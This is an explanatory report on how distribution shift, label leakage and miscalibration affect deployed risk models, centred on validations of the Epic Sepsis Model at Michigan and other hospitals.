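# Harms from distribution shift in deployed models: sepsis prediction, criminal justice, hiring and self-driving cars

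## How training data and real use come apart

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data it is applied to. Researchers in medicine, statistics and computer science also use the terms dataset shift, domain shift and data shift to mean nearly the same thing. For example, a hospital buys a sepsis alert that a company built on other hospitals' patients, as with the widely used Epic Sepsis Model. A court scores today's defendants with a formula based on people arrested years earlier. An employer's software ranks applicants by patterns among people the firm has already hired, and a self-driving car encounters a scene unlike anything in its training footage. In each case, the software keeps producing outputs that look as precise as before.

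Mismatches between training data and real use can delay treatment, keep people in jail, prevent them from getting jobs or cause crashes. It is harder to prove that a mismatch caused the harm in a particular case, because bad design and careless use can also cause these harms.

### From old records to a decision

A risk model is trained on records of people whose outcomes are already known. Each record contains inputs, written x, such as age, heart rate and lab results or the number of previous arrests, and an outcome, written y, which is usually 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A fitting procedure searches for a formula that turns x into a number between 0 and 1 that is as close as possible, on average, to y. Logistic regression, the simplest common version, gives each input a weight, adds the weighted inputs and converts the sum to a number in that range. Larger models use many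 decision trees or the layers of a neural network, but training still means adjusting numbers until the outputs fit the records. A new patient's score is therefore roughly the share of similar patients in the records who had the event.

A risk score triggers a warning or a decision only when it exceeds an alert threshold, which somebody has to choose. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses this choice for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Guidance often sets the threshold for advanced surgery at 10%. This reflects a value judgement that up to nine unnecessary advanced operations are acceptable for each one on a malignant tumour. The threshold matches that judgement only if about 10% of women with a score of 10% have a malignant tumour. If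 their real risk were 3%, surgeons would perform about 32 unnecessary operations for each useful one at that score, far more than the nine considered acceptable.

### Three kinds of shift

Write P(x, y) for the joint distribution, that is, how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs in a population. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses to sort the types of shift:

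P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is the mix of inputs, and P(y | x) is the chance of the outcome for a person with those inputs. P(y) is the base rate, the share of the population with the outcome, and P(x | y) is the mix of inputs among people with a given outcome. Each kind of shift takes its name from the distribution that changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
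|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | A car trained mostly on dry daytime roads drives in snow. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian. |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | Sepsis is rarer at the new hospital, but septic patients there look like septic patients anywhere. |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | Often P(x) | A court starts texting reminders of hearing dates, and defendants with the same record now miss fewer hearings. |

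The rows overlap. By Bayes' rule, a change in P(y) alone also changes P(y | x). For example, a fever is weaker evidence of sepsis where sepsis is rare. A hospital that knows its own base rate can correct for this, because the base rate determines the whole change. The term "concept shift" is clearest when it covers only changes in P(y | x) that the base rate does not explain.

Covariate shift can reduce a model's accuracy even though the link between inputs and outcome stays the same, because models learn that link well where training records are dense and less reliably elsewhere. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) created a covariate shift by training a model to predict Californians' incomes on a sample that was 80% young people, then testing it on a sample with the proportions reversed. Accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points,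 and their analysis attributed the entire loss to the changed mix of inputs.

They had to build that example by hand because most of the natural shifts in their data were of another kind. Among 169 pairs of source and target populations where accuracy dropped by more than 8 points, a change in P(y | x) accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs. The researchers suspect that missing variables are the cause. When they moved an income model from California to Puerto Rico, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%, and adding a variable for English proficiency cut the gap to 2.1 points. Their data were tables of census answers and traffic records, which resemble the data hospitals and courts use for risk scores. Images are probably different, as Liu and colleagues note, because a picture usually contains most of the information needed to identify what it shows. A car's camera system will therefore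 probably fail in different ways than a bail score.

Pure covariate shift and pure label shift are also rare. In an epidemic, a disease becomes more common while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, so neither the covariate shift nor the label shift assumption holds. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give this as a reason not to rely on either assumption.

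### Ranking people and getting the risk right

Researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 578 women, including 414 of the 434 with cancer. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, was therefore 95%. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are true cases, was 414 out of 578, or 72%. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it doesn't flag, was 296 out of 460, or 64%. A doctor responding to an alert can use PPV to estimate the chance that the patient has cancer, whereas sensitivity and specificity apply to patients whose true condition is known, which the doctor doesn't know yet.

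All of these depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the figure developers most often advertise, does not. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would not change its AUROC, though no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery, no matter how likely she was to have cancer.

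Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. Of people given a 10% risk, about 10% should have the outcome. (A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated within particular groups of patients, a separate problem of subgroup calibration.) A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. ADNEX, despite its AUROC of 0.91, underestimated risk in this test, where the women had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

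*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites an example of the opposite error from a study of 2 million British patients. Two models of ten-year heart risk ranked patients about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but Framingham overestimated risk, so at the usual 20% threshold it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

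The AUROC does not show whether a model is well calibrated, and it is often the only measure reported. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning models leave out calibration more often than any other measure.

### What a lower base rate does to the same model

Suppose two hospitals use the same model, with 60% sensitivity and 94% specificity, at the same threshold. The disease affects 7% of patients at one hospital and 2% at the other. Sick patients look the same at both, so this is a pure label shift.

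| Per 10,000 patients | 7% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 700 | 200 |
| Correct alerts (60% of these) | 420 | 120 |
| Patients without the disease | 9,300 | 9,800 |
| False alerts (6% of these) | 558 | 588 |
| PPV | 420 / 978 = 43% | 120 / 708 = 17% |

In general, with base rate π,

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

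Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are all computed from P(x | y), which label shift does not change, so an evaluation that reported only those three would not show that five in six alerts at the second hospital were false.

The scores also overstate every patient's risk. If they were well calibrated at the first hospital, Bayes' rule gives the true odds at the second as the odds in the score multiplied by (0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.07/0.93), or about 0.27. A patient with a score of 20% therefore has a risk of about 6%. The model still ranks patients as well as it did at the first hospital.

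Hoessly (2026) shows in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* that acting on a model's alerts beats treating nobody only if the PPV is higher than the threshold. Suppose both hospitals chose a threshold of 20%, meaning that their doctors would tolerate four false alarms for each true case. The first hospital's PPV of 43% is well above that, but the second's is only 17%, so by the doctors' own weighing of harms, its patients would do better if everyone ignored the alerts. Inflated scores lower the PPV because they push people whose true risk is below the threshold over it. Scores that are too low leave people untreated whose true risk would have justified treatment.

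A difference in base rates may not predict a model's errors. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed with data from 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% did. The higher base rate should have made the model's scores too low there, but they were generally too high, and also too extreme, so something else must have affected them. Scores that are too extreme are usually a sign of overfitting, where a model has learned random noise in its training records. Overfitting is a design fault that would show up on any new patients.

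### From a mismatch to an injured person

A shift harms someone only if the data differ, the difference produces a wrong score, a person or machine acts on that score (or fails to act because of it), and the result hurts someone. Any of these steps can fail to happen. If the alert threshold is 20%, a patient with a true risk of 40% and a score of 60% triggers the same alert that a correct score would. A nurse may look at the patient and dismiss the alert. A false alert may lead only to a blood test, and a missed case does no damage if the staff had already begun treatment.

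Even the step from different data to worse scores is far from automatic. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, a very large label shift, but the two classes sit so far apart that a model which separates them in the old data goes on separating them in the new. They call such shifts benign. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, add that some shifts even improve a model's performance. Not everyone defines the term so as to allow this. In a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, say that dataset shift occurs when a system underperforms because of a mismatch in the data, which makes the damage part of the definition. That suits a warning to doctors. For working out what caused an injury it is safer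 to keep the difference and the damage apart, and to ask three questions:

1. Did the data in use differ from the data behind the model?
2. Did the error follow from that difference?
3. Is there a documented harm to a person?

Evidence on whether the data differed is usually the easiest to get, and it comes from dates, places, equipment and patient numbers. But *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* warns that a lack of visible differences between two datasets does not prove that no shift has taken place.

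It is hard to tell whether the difference caused the error. A useful check is to imagine the model back on the population it was trained on. If it would have made the same mistake there, the shift did not cause the mistake. Zhang and colleagues turn a version of this check into a calculation. They switch the components of the old distribution to their new values in every possible combination, record how performance changes, and give each component its average contribution. The method requires knowing which variables cause which. In their example, a linear model can lose the same amount of accuracy when y causes x and the distribution of y has shifted as when x causes y and the distribution of x has shifted, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the loss alone.

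Many cases lack evidence of actual harm. An alert system's logs seldom show what would have happened to a patient without the system. Courts also have the problem of selective labels, because they learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that person.

### Explanations that compete with shift

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) tell a story about two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles because it was trained on too few pictures of women. She collects more, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague has a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, based on ratings people gave earlier candidates, and it gives women lower scores. He collects more women's records too, but nothing changes because the model already had enough of them and the ratings it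 learned to predict were skewed.

A model can do harm without any distribution shift if it accurately predicts an outcome that is a poor stand-in for what people care about. In criminal justice, the usual stand-in for crime is arrest, and police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others. A model trained to predict arrests would be just as wrong in the town where its developers built it. Bias already present in the training data, which Suresh and Guttag call historical bias, can also do harm without a shift. They point out that even perfectly measured and sampled records can describe patterns nobody should want to repeat. For example, a firm's records may accurately show that it seldom promoted women.

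The last alternative explanation is human misuse. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a tool built to predict future crime that judges use to help decide the length of a sentence. *ECHO (2025)*, a more recent framework for anticipating harms from AI, describes the common pattern as a system going from assisting a decision to making it. Finlayson and colleagues list overreliance among the causes of dataset shift, citing radiologists who relied too heavily on a computer's markings on mammograms and became worse at spotting disease themselves. It seems better to call this misuse, because the X-rays and the women being screened need not have changed.

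Distribution shift and the rival explanations can all apply to the same case. If police in one city make arrests for conduct that police in another ignore, arrests are a poor proxy for crime in both cities, and a model trained in one and used in the other is also subject to concept shift.

### Why naming the shift does not identify its cause

A report of "covariate shift" may not be enough for a hospital to choose the right fix for a failing model. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) opens with a fictional sepsis model that does well at the hospital that developed it and badly at another. The inputs have different distributions at the two sites, so investigators apply the standard remedy for covariate shift, importance weighting, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. This hardly helps, because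 the hospitals use different monitors. The same patient would produce different numbers at each, and the relationship between the recorded vital signs and sepsis differs between the two hospitals. The right fix was to make their measurements comparable.

They argue that a statistical label for a shift describes how the data changed but not why. A changed P(y | x) can mean that the disease now works differently, that some unrecorded background factor has become more common, or that the hospital admits a different selection of patients. These causes can look the same in the data but require different fixes. One of their case studies concerns donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Where doctors prescribe it only to patients with advanced symptoms, a prescription is a strong sign that severe dementia is close. A model that learned this would raise false alarms at a clinic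 that prescribes the drug at the first signs of the disease, because the prescribing policy is different there. A model without the prescription variable would work better at new clinics, though it might be less accurate where it was trained.

Butler and colleagues group the sources of shift into changes in the population, in how institutions select, treat and measure patients, and in what the recorded terms mean. Changes in meaning are easy to overlook. Older criteria for sepsis stressed inflammation. In 2016 an international panel redefined it around organ dysfunction, which changed which patients counted as septic even though their illnesses had not changed. Changes to diagnosis codes can have a similar effect. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict deaths in hospital from the records of more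 than 40,000 patients at a Boston medical centre between 2008 and 2019. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes, and the change coincided with worse predictions. Their method detected both covariate and concept shifts.

The causal approach requires someone to know how the data were produced. Butler and colleagues concede that causal diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that some differences between hospitals, such as workflow and professional habits, may be impossible to diagram.

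## The Epic Sepsis Model and its test at the University of Michigan

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. More than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year, and a third of the patients who die in US hospitals had it during their stay, according to *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022). Early antibiotics appear to reduce deaths, so a few hours' warning can matter a great deal. But the first signs, such as fever, a fast heart rate and a low white blood cell count, can resemble other conditions, according to the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. Doctors often can't be sure that a patient has sepsis until later. Hospitals also want to catch it early because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates.

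Many hospitals got their warning system from Epic Systems, which already supplied their medical records software. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used its sepsis model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

### How version 1 worked

Epic built the first version from the records of about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It is a penalised logistic regression, which means that training discourages large weights to make the model less likely to fit noise. Its inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, lab results, medications and procedures. The output is a score from 0 to 100. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes this score as the estimated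 probability of developing sepsis, given what the record contains at that moment. The software recalculates the score throughout a patient's stay, every 15 minutes in some hospitals. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone without ties to Epic had published a test of it. Bennett and colleagues had tested it on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in 2017 and found an AUROC of 0.73, but one of the researchers worked for Epic. They also found that scores reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for a first lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis.

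### The Michigan validation

Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the university's health system, which had a licence for Epic's model. According to Healthcare Innovation, he became curious about vendors that disclosed little about their tools' performance. In June 2021 he, Andrew Wong and other colleagues published their own test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*.

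The researchers examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The researchers used an alert threshold of 6. They reported the numbers of alerts and missed cases, and the other figures in this table are calculated from those by subtraction.

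| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other two thirds. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, or 18% of all stays, and 12% of those flagged involved sepsis (the positive predictive value).

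The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. MedCity News (2021) reported this as the model classifying patients correctly 63% of the time, but AUROC does not measure the share of correct classifications. At a threshold of 6, the model classified 80% of stays correctly, while a system that never gave an alert would have classified 93% correctly.

The researchers also drew calibration plots and judged the calibration to be poor. These plots group patients by predicted risk and show what share of each group had the outcome, so a well-calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal. The counts in the table also suggest a problem at the low end of the scale. Among patients who never reached a score of 6, 5.4% had sepsis. If the scores were accurate probabilities, these patients' risk would have been below 6%, and a rate of 5.4% would fit only if nearly all of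 them had scored between 5 and 6. This is a rough check, because each score is a new estimate and the counts cover a whole stay. Patients who did reach 6 had a risk of 12%, only about twice as high.

### A score that followed the doctors

Singh traced the gap between Epic's figures and his own to Epic's definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals and even departments. Epic also dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise, and when. If doctors missed a case and nobody billed for it, the patient counted as not having sepsis in the training data.

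The choice of inputs made this worse, because version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics, these orders or their results go into the patient's record and raise the score. The doctor then gets an alert about a condition they already suspected. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer. It makes a model look accurate in a study of old records, even though the model adds little when doctors use it to treat patients.

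Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on this. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. They then calculated the model's performance three times, discarding more of the later scores each time.

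| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The second row nearly matches the 2021 result. In the third row, the PPV is about equal to the base rate, so staff who wanted to find sepsis before a doctor suspected it would have done about as well by picking patients at random.

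Leakage does not explain all of this decline, because records contain less information early in a stay and early sepsis is hard for any model to predict. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues trained a simple comparison model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, as one would expect if it relied on the orders. But the comparison model's poor result suggests that removing the antibiotic input would not have been enough to produce a useful early warning.

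### How much of this was distribution shift

Michigan's patients differed from those in Epic's training data, which came from three other health systems and was at least three years old when the test began. In an editorial published with the 2021 study, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente wrote that a model that works in one setting or period may not work in another, and that this appeared to have happened at Michigan.

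The later results make it hard to accept this as the main explanation. When Kamran and colleagues included every score, the model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.87, higher than any in Epic's documents. It fell to 0.47 when they changed which scores counted but kept the same hospital, patients and definition of sepsis.

The model probably would not do well even at the three health systems it came from, if someone there tested it against clinical criteria and used only the scores from before treatment. The billing-code labels and the antibiotic input are therefore design faults, not effects of distribution shift. They are similar to using arrests as a stand-in for crime.

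These faults also make a model more vulnerable to shift. If another hospital bills for sepsis more readily, patients with the same vital signs are more likely to receive a sepsis code, which is concept shift in the label that Epic chose. How strongly an antibiotic order indicates sepsis also depends on local habits. Kamran and colleagues note that a federal quality measure encourages American hospitals to start sepsis treatment early. Where doctors respond by ordering antibiotics on weaker suspicion, an order is weaker evidence of sepsis than it was in the training data.

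The base rate matters too, as a comparison with Colorado shows. There, at a threshold of 5, the model had a sensitivity of 66% and a PPV of 44%, which together imply a specificity of about 81%. But 18% of the Colorado stays had a sepsis code, while only 6.6% of the Michigan stays counted as sepsis. With Colorado's sensitivity and specificity and Michigan's base rate, the PPV would be

(0.66 × 0.066) / (0.66 × 0.066 + 0.19 × 0.934) ≈ 20%

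So the lower base rate alone could account for most of the drop from 44% to Michigan's 12%. How much of the difference in base rates reflects a real difference between patients is unclear. Colorado's researchers used billing codes to count cases and included only certain wards and intensive care units, and either choice could have raised Colorado's rate.

There is better evidence that the model's performance depends on the hospital. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran version 1 in the background at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at each, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. They list the antibiotic input, the non-clinical labels and limited generalisability as possible reasons for the model's poor record. Distribution shift may well explain why the model did worse at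 Michigan than at some other hospitals, but the gap between Epic's advertised accuracy and the usefulness of its alerts came mostly from how Epic defined and timed sepsis.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that should come before real use. It also said they had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and that doctors and nurses on a ward would want a higher one with fewer false alarms.

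Michigan's hospital operations committee, not the researchers, chose the threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. Raising it would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed. A later study of data from 2019 and 2020 found the same trade-off. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* reports that Epic's model was more accurate than other sepsis scores at its highest thresholds, but it missed a larger share of true cases and warned later. The model's AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

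Epic had a stronger argument about definitions. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that sepsis has no single accepted definition, and that the current international one did not exist when Epic developed the first model. Singh largely agreed that the dispute was about definitions. He said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes were an imprecise definition of sepsis and not the one that matters to patients or health systems. On Twitter he asked people not to "dunk" on the company.

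The two sides also disagreed about secrecy. The Michigan researchers had criticised the spread of confidential documents about model performance that no outside reviewer had checked. Epic replied that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could read the accuracy figures on a website, but neither would have helped a researcher or patient outside those hospitals.

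Epic said that its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Prisma researchers Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, that the odds of a sepsis-related death were 44% lower after their hospital began using the score for screening. They compared one hospital before and after the change, so other improvements there in the same period could have contributed, and they call the study "hypothesis generating".

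A randomised study at one emergency department in Cleveland is better evidence. Yasir Tarabichi and his colleagues assigned patients either to standard care, with the model's alerts silenced, or to care in which staff saw the alerts. The final analysis covered 598 patients, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours on average, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, according to PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis in the Emergency Department*. They also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, 24.1 days compared with 22.5.

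This conflicts with the Michigan results less than it may seem to, because the alerts in Cleveland also went to a pharmacist, who could speed up the blood tests and antibiotics when sepsis seemed likely. Such a reminder can help even if a doctor already suspects sepsis, and the study can't separate the pharmacist's contribution from the model's. Tarabichi argued, in Case Western Reserve University's *Early warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates*, that studies of the score in isolation don't reflect how hospitals would use it. That is a fair objection to judging a warning system by its AUROC alone. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which using Epic's model did not get antibiotics to sepsis patients any sooner.

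### Missed cases, alert fatigue and the evidence of injury

About 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still received timely antibiotics, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Roughly 680 did not. Another 183 patients had a score of 6 or higher but received antibiotics late or not at all. Epic emphasised this group, saying that in real-time use its model would likely have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

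The 183 are 7% of all the patients with sepsis and, going by the counts, about a fifth of those whom clinicians missed (183 out of roughly 870). Some reports mistakenly give 7% as the share of missed patients, which makes Epic's model look worse. Finding those 183 patients would still have taken 6,971 alerts, or 38 for each one. Of the other alerts, 6,128 would have been false and 660 would have been for patients whom doctors treated on time anyway.

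Staff who see many useless warnings start to dismiss even the correct ones, which is called alert fatigue. An alert about a real case of sepsis can add to alert fatigue if the doctor is already treating it. Singh calculated that clinicians who responded only to each patient's first alert would have to evaluate eight people to find one with sepsis, which matches the counts above. Healthcare Innovation reports 15 for a similar policy, and 109 if clinicians re-evaluated patients at every high score to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

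These figures estimate a burden that nobody at Michigan experienced during the stays the 2021 study covered. Kamran and colleagues note that the earlier team had excluded hospitalisations in which the model could have alerted staff. This made the test cleaner, since alerts could not have changed the treatment, but it also meant that the study could not observe tired nurses ignoring warnings or doctors feeling reassured by low scores.

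*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023, when version 1 was in live use and interrupting doctors and nurses with pop-up alerts. Only 7.6% of the alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis during their stay, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. The researchers warned of alert fatigue but did not measure how often staff dismissed alerts, and they could not assess how the alerts affected patients.

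None of these studies shows that the model injured or killed anyone. Kamran and colleagues say that false alarms may cause harm by leading to unnecessary antibiotics or drawing staff away from septic patients who have no alert. The Cleveland study checked for the first kind of harm, and its published account, *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration using a provider and pharmacist facing sepsis*, reports that undesirable or potentially harmful interventions did not increase. The model failed to help the 680 or so Michigan patients who had neither an alert nor timely antibiotics, but their treatment would have been late without it too.

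The most serious cases might not appear in such data. The Houston researchers counted a patient as septic only if someone had ordered a blood culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used a similar definition in 2026 and acknowledge that it leaves out patients who never received treatment for sepsis. If a doctor stopped looking for sepsis because of a low score and nobody recognised the infection, the researchers would count that patient as a correct negative.

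In August 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. The Houston hospitals still switched on version 1 that December, a year and a half after the Michigan study came out. Michigan continued to use version 1 for alerts until it moved to the new version in late 2024. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1, and 95 had adopted version 2.

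## Which patients and hospitals a sepsis score misjudges

Version 1 of Epic's model was poorly calibrated for Michigan's patients as a whole. Showing that it misjudged particular kinds of patients, such as the old, the very ill or members of one ethnic group, would take separate evidence, because a model can be wrong on average without being worse for any one group. Even a model that is right on average can be wrong for every group, if it overestimates risk for some and underestimates it for others.

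### Errors that cancel out

A risk score has subgroup calibration if, within each group of patients, the share who develop the outcome matches the predicted risk. For example, if a hospital's model gives each of 1,000 patients a sepsis risk of 10%, about 10% of the patients in each group should develop sepsis.

| | Patients | Predicted cases | Actual cases | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 50 | 75 | 15% |
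| Group B | 500 | 50 | 25 | 5% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% |

A calibration plot for the whole hospital would look perfect, because the underestimate in group A cancels the overestimate in group B. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) defines a common summary figure, the expected calibration error, as the average gap between predicted and observed frequency across levels of predicted risk, with more weight on levels with more patients. This error is zero for the whole hospital, even though it is five percentage points within each group.

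The errors cancel only because the groups are the same size. At a hospital where 900 of every 1,000 patients belong to group A, the same model would still predict 100 cases, but 140 would occur. Group A's scores were too low at the first hospital as well, so a distribution shift that changes only the mix of groups can expose errors the model already had.

A score can also rank patients equally well in two subgroups yet be miscalibrated for both. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* examines an organ failure score that predicts death in intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.77 for both men and women, but it slightly overpredicted deaths among men and underpredicted them among women. The largest error was for the 14% of patients with no recorded race. Their odds of dying were roughly 1.9 times what the score predicted, and they died at almost twice the overall rate.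 Some may have arrived too ill for staff to ask their race.

### Hospitals with sicker patients

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance*, compared how Epic's original model performed at nine hospitals. The study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model was worse at ranking patients by sepsis risk at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. Chemotherapy, for example, lowers the white blood cell count, and a low count is also a sign of sepsis.

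This evidence compares only nine hospitals, and it does not show that the model ranks cancer patients worse than other patients in the same hospital. It also does not show whether the model is well calibrated, because AUROC can fall even when every score is correct. Suppose half the patients on one ward have a 2% risk and half have an 18% risk, while on another ward the risks are 8% and 12%. The average risk is 10% on both wards, but a model that scored every patient correctly would have an AUROC of 0.72 on the first and 0.56 on the second. When patients are all fairly ill, their risks are closer together, so no model can rank them as well.

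Some evidence suggests that the signs of sepsis differ from ward to ward. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* looked at nine services within one hospital. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. Only lactate had a significant association in all nine services. Smaller services produce fewer significant results even when the associations are equally strong, so these percentages probably exaggerate the contrast. But if a high white cell count is a much stronger sign of sepsis in one department than in another, a model trained mostly on the first is subject to concept shift in the second.

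### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 of Epic's model is a series of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Epic trained it on the 2016 clinical definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own past patients.

Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems just after each switched to version 2. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 of them. To compare the systems fairly, they found the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one and measured the model's performance at that threshold.

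| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

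Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, but most of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. The share who did ranged from 13% at Michigan to 26% in Oregon, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1 at the same sensitivity.

Copying another hospital's threshold could cause serious errors. If Michigan raised its threshold from 14 to Emory's 37, it would miss more than 40% of its sepsis cases, and probably many more, since raising a threshold can only lower sensitivity. Emory would catch more cases with Michigan's threshold, but its staff would have to deal with more false alarms.

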